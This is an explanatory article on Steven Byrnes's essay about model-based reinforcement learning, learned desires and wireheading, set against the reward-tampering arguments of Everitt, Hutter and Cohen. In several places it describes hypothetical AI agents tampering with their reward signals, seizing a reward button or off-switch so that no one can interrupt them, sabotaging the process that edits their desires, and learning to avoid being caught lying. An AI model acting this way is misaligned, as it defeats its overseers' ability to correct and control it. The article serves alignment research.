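# Steven Byrnes on model-based reinforcement learning, learned desires and wireheading

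## The post and the ideas it assumes

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* is an essay on AI safety that Steven Byrnes published on 14 July 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. It concerns agents that learn from rewards ("RL" is short for reinforcement learning) and plan ahead using a learned model of the world. Byrnes argues that such an agent is generally trying to do something, but is generally not trying to collect as much reward as possible. An agent that could tamper with its own reward therefore might or might not do so, depending on what it has come to want.

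Byrnes is a physicist by training and a Research Fellow at Astera, a non-profit science foundation. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley, did a postdoc at Harvard, and worked from 2015 to 2021 at Draper, a research and development laboratory in the Boston area, on subjects from atomic clocks to brain-computer interfaces. Since March 2021 he has worked professionally on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do all the intellectual work people do. He approaches it mostly through neuroscience.

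### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns how to behave from a score it receives as it acts. Suppose someone tries a bun from a bakery for the first time. The sugar triggers an innate brain circuit that produces a burst of reward. This circuit is a reward function, a fixed rule that scores what happens to the agent. In a machine, it would be a piece of code. The function's output at each moment is the reward signal, which in this example is 6 when the person eats the bun.

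The newcomer had expected an ordinary bun, worth 2, but got one worth 6. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward predicted, here 6 − 2 = +4, and it drives learning. If the learning rule closes half the gap each time, the prediction rises to 4 after the first bun, 5 after the second and 5.5 after the third, while the errors shrink from 4 to 2 to 1. Once the bun is exactly as good as expected, the error is zero and the prediction stops changing, though the bun tastes as good as ever. A stale bun would produce a negative error and lower the prediction.

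An agent that could only predict the reward from its next mouthful would not walk to the bakery, because the walk itself brings no reward. It also needs a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward that a situation, thought or plan will bring. In the standard method, temporal-difference learning, the agent moves its estimate for each moment towards the reward received at that moment plus its estimate for the next moment. Value thus spreads backwards from the bun to the shop door, then to the street corner, and eventually to the idea of leaving home ten minutes early.

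Model-free reinforcement learning has no built-in step in which the agent works out consequences. Often it trains a policy, which maps situations straight to actions, such as turning left at a particular corner. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* explains that such a policy is specialised to the rewards that trained it, so the network needs retraining if the reward function changes. The policy also has to be relearned when the world changes. If the bakery closes, the newcomer keeps turning left until enough wasted trips have broken the habit. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world-model, a learned, predictive picture of the agent and its surroundings. With a world-model, a newcomer who hears that the bakery has closed can imagine the walk, foresee the locked door and go somewhere else.

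### What Byrnes means by a model-based agent

Byrnes concedes that model-based RL is a "big category with blurry boundaries". Many papers keep the name for programs that step through an imagined future one moment at a time, and he uses it more broadly. His agent does the following:

- It builds a predictive model of itself and its world out of its past actions and observations. (The bakery sells out by nine.)
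- It builds a predictive model of its rewards, both the immediate ones and the longer-term total, out of a lifetime of receiving them. (Those buns are good.)
- It takes the actions that, according to these models, will lead to high future reward. (Leave early.)

Byrnes adds a condition to the second item, which is that the agent cannot query its reward function about hypothetical cases. The newcomer can't find out how the taste circuit would score a cardamom bun without eating one, and until then can only guess from experience with other buns. Byrnes's own example is someone who expects not to enjoy a film a second time and then enjoys it even more. Much of his argument depends on this condition. Without it, the agent could plan by running every imagined future through the reward function itself. Instead, it has to plan with a learned substitute, which may score a future quite differently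 from the way the reward function would when that future arrives.

The substitute has two parts because a planner needs both a value function and a reward model, which predicts the reward at each step. Suppose the newcomer imagines the whole errand. Standing at the counter has a value of 6, and walking out afterwards with an empty paper bag has a value of 0. This drop could mean that the estimates were wrong, or that the newcomer received the 6 points in between by eating the bun. The value function alone can't distinguish these cases, but a reward model can, because it predicts the reward for eating the bun. Byrnes takes the pairing from MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind and his usual example of an existing system that resembles the design he has in mind.

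All these parts are separate in the source code. The programmers may be unable to interpret the contents of the world-model or the value function, but they can tell where each one is stored in the computer's memory.

Byrnes argues that an agent can choose its actions by predicted reward without pursuing reward. The newcomer's value function gives high scores to buns and to the street where they are sold, because buns brought reward in the past. When planning the morning walk, the newcomer wants a bun. The reward signal need not appear anywhere in the plan, and many people never learn that their brains contain one. The scores come from a simple updating process, which Byrnes treats as distinct from the agent whose desires it edits.

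### Wireheading

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the original source as a 1954 paper by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat pushed a bar to send current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain. With such a wire, the newcomer could get the 6 points without the bun.

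Wireheading, in the general sense, means getting reward by acting on the reward signal itself instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The definition covers both animals and machines, and *How likely is wireheading* applies the word to various organisms that "fake their reward signals". Wireheading is one kind of specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on its reward function in ways the designers did not intend. Eating a bun made with artificial sweetener is specification gaming but not wireheading. The sweetener activates the tongue's sweetness receptors and the reward circuit fires as it should, but the body gets none of the energy that makes a taste for sugar useful. A wire in the brain would instead bypass the tongue and stimulate the circuit directly.

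For artificial agents, the obvious worry is that a robot whose owner rewards it by pressing a button on a remote control could get far more reward by taking the remote than by doing its chores. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this worry in 2011 with the "delusion box", a device that an agent can use to raise the reward it observes. Hibbard calls the box a precise analogy to the rat's bar, and reports Ring and Orseau's result that reinforcement-learning agents will choose to wirehead.

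That may be compatible with Byrnes's "might or might not", though it seems to contradict it. A commenter on his post observed that most analyses of this kind assume that the agent maximises future reward, and that they can be right about planning agents designed to do so but wrong about agents that have merely learned from reward. An agent built to maximise the number it observes will use the box. For an agent that has learned to want buns, it depends on whether it has also learned to want the number.

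### How Byrnes came to the question

Byrnes was already arguing about this in 2020, in *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of Numenta, a company that bases AI research on theories of the neocortex. The other party thought it highly likely that a brain-like AGI with access to its own workings would wirehead. Byrnes replied that he had no idea how likely it was. He thinks the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, only memorise which patterns of activity in the neocortex have led to reward, without understanding the world. Someone who has never wireheaded may know that it would bring an enormous reward, but they don't crave it, because the thought "I am going to wirehead now" has never led to reward. The thought "I am going to feel really good" has, so it is somewhat motivating, though concern for one's family can outweigh it. After a single try, the basal ganglia have memorised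 that wireheading leads to reward, and the person becomes addicted.

On this account, it matters a great deal when an AGI gains access to its reward channel. Byrnes expected a "baby" AGI with easy access to try wireheading at once and then do nothing else. If the AGI first grew into a knowledgeable adult, and only then received access and an explanation, his answer was "maybe, maybe not". He was also undecided about how dangerous a wireheading AGI would be. It might be as incapable of thought as a person in the middle of an intense drug high, in which case someone could switch it off. Or it might still be able to think, and seize control of the off-switch so that nobody could ever interrupt its reward.

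The technical setting came from a different debate, about mesa-optimisation. Many writers on AI safety worried that training might produce a network which itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal might differ from the one the training rewarded. Vladimir Mikulik had summarised the worry in the slogan "Utility ≠ Reward", where "utility" stands for whatever the trained system pursues. The debate mostly concerned model-free learning, in which foresighted planning may or may not emerge inside the network. In July 2020, Byrnes's *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* compared this picture with one in which planning is part of the design and rewards steer the planner as it runs.

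Byrnes developed that alternative in *My AGI Threat Model*, in March 2021. The AGI he imagined has a world-model, a value function and a planner, which all start from random settings and keep learning for as long as the system runs. It also has a reward function, which the programmers write. Byrnes argued that the value function is bound to differ from the reward function, if only because they take different inputs. The value function scores concepts in the world-model, while the reward function scores whatever the programmers have connected it to. He also expected the programmers to connect it to something crude, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, since far more people work on learning algorithms than on what to reward.

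The July 2021 post considers wireheading in a system with this design and applies Mikulik's slogan to it. The system is known to plan, because its programmers built it to. But what it plans for depends on what it has learned, so utility and reward can still differ.

Byrnes then wrote *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a book-length series of fifteen posts for readers with no background, about half of them on neuroscience. He has kept revising it, making extensive edits in mid-2024 and announcing a new version on 23 January 2026 in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. In the later revisions and in other posts from 2025 and 2026, he also returns to the question of whether further learning would lead such an agent to pursue its reward.

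### Why this design

Byrnes does not recommend building AGI this way. In the July 2021 post he calls the arrangement "just awful", partly because the agent would by default want to sabotage the process that edits its desires and partly because nobody could easily check how well that process was working. He studies it because he thinks it would produce a powerful AGI and is not sure anyone will come up with another idea that would.

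*My AGI Threat Model* gives the longer case. The design is a natural extension of systems that researchers already build, such as MuZero. Byrnes also believes that human intelligence works roughly this way. If it does, the route certainly leads to general intelligence, which no one can say of a route without a living example. Neuroscientists who try to understand the brain's learning algorithms would then also be helping AI researchers build the machine, whether they meant to or not.

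Much of the post depends on a contested claim about the brain. Byrnes holds that the cortex learns its world-model from scratch within a lifetime, and that the reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the direct or indirect source of every human desire, including compassion and justice. In the 2026 announcement, he surveys opinion in what he admits is a caricature. He says connectionist modellers such as Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of the learning-from-scratch view, while most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject it because they think evolution supplied the cortex with specialised modules. If Pinker's side is right, Byrnes loses his best reason for expecting anyone to reach AGI through model-based reinforcement learning. His argument about wireheading would be unaffected, because it depends on how the parts of the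 agent fit together and would apply to any machine with those parts.

No machine of this kind has reached general intelligence. Byrnes calls the brain's algorithm a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning, and in January 2026 he guessed that superintelligent AI of this type was 5 to 25 years away, though he said it could well be sooner or later. He calls today's language models "officially off-topic". He puts them in a profoundly different class of algorithm from RL agents because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people, and he warns against extrapolating from one class to the other. By that reasoning, neither a chatbot that behaves well nor one that cheats on its tests is evidence of whether a brain-like AGI would seize its reward signal.

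## How reward shapes what the agent wants

Byrnes splits a learning agent into two parts. One is a desire-driven agent he names DEDRA, which starts with no desires. The other is the updating process, which edits DEDRA's desires and which he describes as a "little demon" that gets inside its head.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses "desire" for anything in the agent's thinking that makes it choose one option over another. The word covers wanting to get out of debt, giving in to another cigarette and liking a song. Byrnes avoids "goal" and "utility" because they suggest a consistent set of aims for the future, whereas a person can want both to get up early and to stay in bed. If someone says they exercised without wanting to, Byrnes replies that they must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it appealing on balance. He admits that this is almost true by definition.

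The updating process compares the reward signal with DEDRA's own evaluation of how well things are going. When the two differ, it changes DEDRA's desires to bring the evaluation closer to the reward. It does not understand the world, what produces the reward or what the desires mean, so it relies on a rule of thumb. It raises or lowers the value of whatever DEDRA is thinking about at the time, because that probably had something to do with the difference.

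In RL terms, DEDRA consists of the world-model, the planner, the value function and the reward model. Its desires are stored in the last two. The demon is the learning rule that adjusts them after a reward prediction error. DEDRA can resolve some inconsistencies without the demon. Suppose the newcomer's value function gives a Sunday trip to the bakery a 6, but the reward model predicts no reward because the shop closes on Sundays. The newcomer can notice the mismatch while still in bed and correct one estimate to fit the other. This only makes the estimates consistent with each other. Only the learning rule can systematically shift desires towards particular things in the world, a role Byrnes calls "normative grounding".

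Byrnes describes the whole system as a reward-maximizing agent and DEDRA, inside it, as a desire-driven one. "Maximizing" overstates what the updating process does, since it only corrects estimates after the fact and never looks ahead or chooses an action. DEDRA chooses the actions, and it wants buns. Over many mornings, the combination tends to produce behaviour that brings more reward, at least in situations that come up often.

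This arrangement solves a practical problem for programmers. A machine that learns about the world by finding patterns, and then patterns among those patterns, ends up with a huge tangle of unlabelled items. Programmers can't write "want buns" into the code in advance because they don't know which items will come to stand for buns. A rule that changes the value of whichever items are active doesn't need labels.

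### One update, worked through

The post imagines a situation that is worth 10 points of desire to DEDRA and then brings −5 points of reward, but it gives no formula. The illustration below, which is not Byrnes's own, puts his two numbers into a simple linear learning rule.

Each concept i has a value w_i. The number x_i is 1 if the agent is thinking about the concept and 0 if it isn't. The agent's evaluation of the moment, V, is the sum of the values of the active concepts. After each reward, every value changes as follows:

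change in w_i = α × (reward − V) × x_i

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, and α sets the size of the update. To keep the arithmetic simple, each visit to the bakery counts as a single step with no later rewards to add.

By now the newcomer values a bun at 10. One morning an accordionist is playing outside the shop. The newcomer has no feelings about accordions, so that concept has a value of 0. Both concepts are active, so V is 10. The bun turns out to be mouldy and the reward is −5. The error is −15, and with α at 0.2 each concept loses 3 points. The bun falls to 7 and the accordion to −3, which sum to 4. A second mouldy bun, with the same music, produces an error of −9. The bun falls to 5.2 and the accordion to −4.8, which sum to 0.4.

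The accordion has taken half the blame, and more mouldy buns will not correct this. The values stop changing when they sum to −5, with the bun at 2.5 and the accordion at −7.5. The newcomer then predicts the reward perfectly, but still likes buns and can't stand the accordion. Hearing the accordion on its own, with no bun and no reward, would start to correct the mistake by raising its value to −6, but the newcomer may now avoid it. Real credit assignment need not split the blame evenly, since it also depends on timing and on which concepts already predict the reward.

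### Why desires and reward cannot coincide

Even if the updating process never assigned credit or blame to the wrong thing, an agent's desires would still differ from its reward function because, as *My AGI Threat Model* points out, the two have different inputs. An agent can't like a sensory pattern it has never conceived of, and won't plan to bring one about, even if the reward function would score it highly. Conversely, a person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which can't be evaluated using signals from taste buds or pain receptors. A reward function that could evaluate such ideas would presumably have to be an AGI itself, reading the first one's thoughts.

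Some philosophers tie desire to reward much more closely than Byrnes does. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* describes Arpaly and Schroeder's theory that to desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a specific kind of learning. Byrnes treats reward as a cause of desire, not as what desire consists in, so an agent can want something that has never triggered such learning and never will.

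Both functions can evaluate buns, and in such cases Byrnes thinks learning will "maybe sometimes" close the gap between them eventually, especially if the reward function is simple, but not reliably. One obstacle is that the same history of rewards fits many different desires. Suppose an AI receives a negative reward each time someone catches it lying. It could learn to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught. Both desires fit every reward so far, so prediction errors can't distinguish them, and the difference appears only when the AI has a chance to lie undetected. A desire for the reward signal itself also fits any history of rewards.

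The agent can also assign credit to the wrong concept, as it did with the accordion. Byrnes's human example is the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, when she was coming down with the flu.

An agent's desires can also conflict. Byrnes likes the idea of eating candy and also the idea of not eating it, and he points out that he can act on the second desire when he isn't hungry by throwing all the candy away. Similarly, an AGI designed to have a balance of motives could act on one of them in a way that disables the rest, and its designers might not be able to predict which one. This could happen even if they intended a single motive, because what looks like one aim to the programmer may attach to several competing concepts in the agent's world-model.

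In the July 2021 post, Byrnes treats some inconsistency in the agent's desires as inevitable. The updating process has to keep changing those desires even though the agent hasn't thought through how all the parts of its world-model relate. The agent can therefore want to run an errand when it thinks of it as "getting a bun" but not when it thinks of it as "going out in the rain". Byrnes thinks such conflicts may lessen over time, but "it's no sure thing".

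Finally, the concepts themselves can change. An AGI might want to do what its programmer wants, at a stage when it pictures the programmer as a single rational agent. Later it learns that the programmer has contradictory wishes that depend on context, and it is no longer clear what the old desire refers to. This could happen without warning. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AGI has been scrupulously helpful for seven years when it reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. The reward function is the same as before. (Byrnes also lists the agent's own efforts to protect its desires from change.)

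### Adding a second layer

In the simplest version of this account, desires change only through prediction errors. A newcomer who has just eaten six buns still values the seventh at 10, until eating it turns out to be less rewarding than predicted. An agent can learn from reward alone that buns are good when it is hungry and bad when it is full, but only through trial and error in both conditions.

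Byrnes therefore describes a variant, which he thinks is closer to how humans and other animals work. In this variant, the updating process trains perhaps dozens of "assessment functions" instead of editing desirability directly. Each function predicts one concrete consequence of a plan, such as eating a lot, tasting salt or wincing. A much simpler function then combines these predictions into a single score, and the state of the body can change how it combines them. As an illustration, suppose the newcomer's plan scores 0.9 on "will lead to eating". The plan is worth 9 if hunger multiplies that assessment by 10, and −3.6 if a full stomach multiplies it by −4. The change is immediate and requires no learning.

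Byrnes also likes this design for AI safety because a short list of named predictions would be easier to inspect than one opaque score. A supervisor might also be able to redirect an AGI immediately, even in the middle of a complicated plan. He concedes that he has no specific proposal for which assessments to use or how to train them.

The second layer also changes what counts as reward. In textbook RL, the reward comes entirely from the world and the prediction entirely from what the agent has learned. In the two-layer version, someone thinks of eating a salty cracker and a learned assessment predicts salt. The brainstem, which gets information about salt levels directly from the body, then rewards the thought before the person has a cracker. This reward is partly learned and partly grounded in fact. Byrnes considers it a possible compromise for AGI, which would need many reward signals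 a second to guide its thinking, while actual feedback, such as from humans, is rare and expensive. The drawback is that a mistaken assessment now produces a mistaken reward.

### The salt-deprived rats

The main experiment behind the two-layer idea is in Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*. They repeatedly exposed twelve rats to three levers in a test chamber. When one metal lever came out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube delivered an intensely salty solution into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall preceded sugar solution, and a third lever preceded nothing. Pressing a lever did not affect what the rats received. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some stayed pressed against the far wall.

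After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the bodily signals of severe sodium deficiency, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers again without any solution. Although the rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting, they went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day.

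The rats' behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. When the researchers delivered the salt solution later that day, the rats' facial reactions mostly showed pleasure. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, again without first retasting the solution at that strength.

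The linear rule can't produce this result, because the salt lever had a negative value and, without a new reward, there was no error to change it. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, where Byrnes first discussed the experiment in 2020, argues that no agent could do what the rats did if it learned about its reward function only by observing past rewards. An agent could do it by running imagined futures through the reward function itself. Byrnes doubts that brains can do this, because the real calculation involves thousands of pain receptors, circulating hormones and several brain regions.

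Robinson and Berridge explain the switch with a model that adds a term for the body's current state, log κ, to the value the rat has learned. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the lever keeps its negative value. Salt deficiency makes κ much larger, so the total becomes positive. They stress that the rat must draw on a memory that the lever predicts saltiness, not on a memory of how good the saltiness was.

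Byrnes's later *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) makes a similar division and assigns the parts to regions of the brain. The learned predictors are "Thought Assessors", mostly in the striatum and nearby structures. One of them estimates how good a thought is overall and corresponds to the value function. Hundreds of smaller ones predict bodily matters such as salt or nausea. The "Steering Subsystem", made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate circuits that respond to these predictions, and it can override the overall estimate. When the lever appeared, the rats' Thought Assessors predicted salt as before, but the Steering Subsystem, now detecting a salt deficiency, responded positively to that prediction.

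In 2020, Byrnes interpreted the rat's nibbling on the lever as a plan to get salt. Two years later, in a comment on the post, he pointed out that the lever never did anything. He now thinks the brainstem's approval drove the rat to carry on vigorously with whatever it had in mind, which happened to be the lever.

Another experiment seems to contradict this result. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty, with both devices disconnected. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar-water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain. Unlike the salt-deprived rats, the others had to learn from experience what would satisfy the new need.

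Byrnes suspects that timing explains most of the difference. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the solution arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that bodily predictions fade over a few seconds or a few extra steps, while the overall estimate of value extends much further ahead. In an earlier study by Balleine, rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not go into the food dispenser, as if their lack of appetite registered only when they got close. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was near the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, since after such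 a morning even the thought of distant watermelon can cause nausea.

He is also unsure that the salt experiment requires two layers. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times, and some of their feed must have tasted a little salty. If so, an ordinary value function might have learned that salt is good when the rat lacks it, and generalized to a much stronger solution. The original experiment doesn't rule this out, though it isn't his main guess.

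It is also unclear whether the craving depends on dopamine, the brain's best-known reward signal. Robinson and Berridge examined a separate group of rats and found the largest rise in neural activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives dopamine. The later rat study *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently depending on the body's sodium balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on the animals' appetite for salt.

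Byrnes had presented the experiment as a success for the genome, which was "trying" to give rats the goal of eating salt when they lack it. In a comment, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this importantly false. He argued that evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but the rats ended up with no concept of fitness, only complicated machinery that happened to serve it. Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky was comparing evolution to the training of a neural network, while he himself was comparing the genome to a programmer who already has a learning algorithm and writes the code that steers it. The experiment can't show which comparison is better, because that depends on how people will build AGI.

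### Does the brain have a reward function?

Some neuroscientists doubt that animals have a separate, fixed reward function. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nature doesn't award points the way a video game does. It also isn't obvious that the brain has a dedicated channel for reward, distinct from the senses. The taste of an apple is an observation like any other, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. They call this the "reward paradox".

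In the theory Juechems and Summerfield favour, an animal keeps track of its current state and of desired states, or setpoints, and reward is the reduction in the distance between them. If an animal is 5 units short of water and drinks 2, its shortfall drops to 3 and the reward is 2. Once it has all the water it needs, the same drink brings no reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this kind of model to salt, adding a measure of bodily imbalance to a standard RL agent. Byrnes could accept most of this, since his Steering Subsystem also responds to the state of the body, and Juechems and Summerfield agree that the setpoints for food and water are innate.

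The real disagreement is over ambitions such as becoming a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire new setpoints as they learn, for career, money or moral worth, and that progress towards them is rewarding in the same way. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* cites findings that lend this some support. People can decide that an unfamiliar outcome counts as success and then learn from it, and subcortical reward circuits take part. If learned goals help determine reward, DEDRA's desires would help set the standard the updating process uses to correct them.

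Part of the dispute is about what "reward function" means. *On the origin of the reward function* explores how people might acquire one through conditioning and social learning. But it counts that function as part of the knowledge a planner uses, alongside beliefs about what each action leads to, so the function is closer to Byrnes's reward model than to the innate circuits he has in mind. Kiefer (2025) raises a more radical objection in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, which cites Byrnes's steering subsystem among the ideas that AI designers might borrow from the brain. Kiefer thinks living things are driven not only by built-in reward functions but also by the spontaneous variability of their own internal states.

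Juechems and Summerfield treat reward as a measure of progress towards a goal, so it can't also explain why someone adopted the goal. They acknowledge this gap and say they don't know how people adopt goals. Byrnes's answer is that any chain of reasons for wanting something must end in something that simply feels good or bad, and he thinks only an innate drive can supply that feeling. His argument doesn't identify which drive makes someone want to become a lawyer, for example.

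The dispute matters for machines mainly because Byrnes often uses people to illustrate how an AGI would behave. Those comparisons are weaker if human goals can generate their own rewards.

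## When the agent would want the reward signal itself

Researchers who model reward-seeking agents mathematically have often reached a firmer conclusion than Byrnes's "might or might not". In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) consider an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 when it wins and −1 when it loses. They argue that a moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board.

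Their reward-maximising agent picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

Here B(s | a) is the agent's estimate of the probability that the action leads to state s, B(r | s) is its estimate of the probability that it then observes reward r, and the sum runs over all states and rewards. Suppose the agent expects to win 60% of the games it plays honestly. Playing honestly is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If tampering works 95% of the time but takes so long that the agent always loses the actual game, tampering is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the agent tampers.

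Everitt and Hutter contrast this with a utility agent, whose formula uses a score for the state of the world instead of the reward. With the same numbers, playing is still worth 0.2, but tampering is worth −1 because it loses the game. However, someone has to write the scoring rule in advance, which is hard for a vague aim such as making people happy, and harder still if the designers can't interpret the agent's picture of the world.

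Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* about an agent that has to learn what its reward stands for. Cohen and Hutter explain the reasoning with a thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation). A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sees the number through a camera. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view, so the agent can't tell which one matters. A rational agent should test this, for example by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the box. The reward turns out to match the number on the paper, so from then on the agent works to control what the camera sees.

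The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Three of them are that the agent can think of hypotheses at least as well as a person, that it loses little by running the experiment, and that it has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis about the camera. Cohen grants that an agent that has only seen chessboards might well have such a bias, since "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler theory than "the world is the Earth, and a computer somewhere on it is simulating chess". But he expects agents that do economically useful work to need a model of the real world.

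### Judging plans by present desires

Byrnes disagrees about how the agent scores a plan. In his account, the agent evaluates an imagined future with its current value function, so knowing that tampering would bring a large reward gives it no reason to tamper unless something about the plan already appeals to it.

Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels mostly neutral about the idea of taking it. Hearsay and neuroscience papers have barely changed how his brain values that idea. First-hand experience would change it a great deal, which is why people get addicted to cocaine by taking it rather than by reading about it.

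Hibbard had earlier explained in similar terms why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict, but whereas Byrnes simply isn't tempted, Hibbard is put off by a loss he foresees. His world-model predicts that addiction would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his relationship with his wife, and he judges that outcome bad by his present motives.

Byrnes compares his agent to an "observation-utility agent", a design that dates back to Daniel Dewey's work in 2011. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, explains the design with an imaginary box that calculates how good things are. If the agent learns to predict the box's output and tries to maximise it, the agent will tamper with the box as soon as that raises the output. The designers could instead have the agent use the box to evaluate each future it imagines. When such an agent considers tampering, the current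 box does not give the resulting future a higher score.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this approach current-reward-function optimization in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In their example, an agent pushes objects around a grid and earns a point for each diamond in a goal area, minus a point for each rock. Suppose the agent could change the rule so that each rock also earned a point, and then deliver one diamond and three rocks. An agent that maximises future reward expects 4 points from this plan. An agent that scores the plan by the current rule gets −2, so it leaves the rule alone.

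Byrnes's agent also judges by its present standards, but the updating process keeps changing them. Demski thought the comparison reasonable when Byrnes put it to him, but warned that it is hard to see what evidence would ever rule out the interpretation that the reward is about itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the same ambiguity and assume that the agent treats it as an open question about its goal. Byrnes's agent already has desires, and it can use a theory about where rewards come from to pursue them, but it isn't trying to discover what its reward means.

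In a later exchange, Byrnes imagined an agent that receives a reward whenever a red button on the wall gets pressed. He expects the agent to want the button pressed and to seize control of it if it can. It won't necessarily want to open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it understands the wiring. Shorting the wire would destroy what the agent considers the best thing in the world and brainwash it into no longer caring about the button.

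The other participant found this brittle. A dim agent would enjoy videos of the button, a brighter one would want real presses, and a slightly brighter one than that would notice the wire. Byrnes answered that the agent would soon lose interest in videos because no reward follows them. Experience doesn't correct a desire for the button this way, because each press does bring a reward.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes said only that a robot with a remote-control reward button might or might not want to grab the remote. In the later example, he thinks the agent will probably take the button, and he is unsure only about the wire.

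### Could the agent foresee the payoff?

The commenter who defended the standard argument as applied to planners designed to maximise future reward also wished that people making such arguments would say which kind of agent they expect to be built. Everitt and colleagues do so by defining an RL agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal. That definition excludes an agent that has learned to want buns, so to that extent the two sides are discussing different kinds of agent.

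However, the machines are not so easy to tell apart, because Byrnes's agent also learns a model of its rewards. Suppose an AI's world-model includes its reward register, the place in memory that holds the reward signal. The number in the register has always equalled the reward, so a reward model that reads this number fits all the AI's experience. For the plan "set the register to 100", that model predicts a reward of 100, though the AI has never tried the plan. A reward model that counts completed chores may fit the experience equally well, but it predicts no reward from the plan. Byrnes's reply succeeds if the AI has learned to count chores and fails if it has learned to read the register, and having a world-model doesn't settle which it will learn.

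A commenter on *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* objected that arguments like Byrnes's assume a weak learning algorithm, one that makes slight adjustments to the agent based on its behaviour. A stronger algorithm could do some planning. If human reward circuitry planned, it might subtly steer people towards addictive things before their neocortex recognised them as addictive.

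Cohen objects that an agent can't be extremely good at collecting reward in general without trying to. He imagines dropping an agent into one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 plays of each. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence, work out where the reward comes from and then go after it. Once the agent has found that this strategy works in games, it should at least consider using it elsewhere.

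People come to want a game's score itself, but most don't come to want their own dopamine. Cohen explains this by saying that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Many human desires are innate, such as attraction to other people before any sexual experience, and he suspects that other instincts cancel the appeal of "dopamine cheat codes". Byrnes instead concludes that reinforcement learning is the right account of the brain, so being a reinforcement learner does not imply craving cocaine.

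Attraction doesn't refute Byrnes, since he thinks the brainstem processes sensory input separately from the cortex. The brainstem could therefore reward the sight of another person without locating a learned concept. But if the indifference to cocaine could come from either an instinct or the way learning works, it can't show that an AI without human instincts would be equally indifferent.

### Weak and strong drives

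An agent has a weak wireheading drive if it wants more reward, other things equal, and a strong one if it cares about nothing else. If wanting reward is roughly the same as wanting to feel good, nearly all people have the weak drive and hardly any have the strong one. Byrnes doubts that wanting reward and wanting to feel good are quite the same, because pleasure has a complicated relationship with the brain's actual reward signal.

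Byrnes expects the weak drive by default because the agent will sometimes be thinking about reward itself when an unexpected reward arrives, and the concept of reward will then get some of the credit. Food, friendship and anything else the agent is thinking about when unexpected rewards arrive also get credit, so reward is unlikely to become the only thing it wants.

Byrnes considers the strong drive trivially easy to avoid, since the agent won't have it if credit assignment has ever made anything else attractive. Avoiding the weak drive altogether is much harder. Developers might have to find the concept of reward inside the world-model and lock its value at neutral, which would take interpretability tools that he can only vaguely imagine. A commenter suggested not feeding the reward signal into the world-model, but conceded that this would fail once the AI began to inspect its own running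 code.

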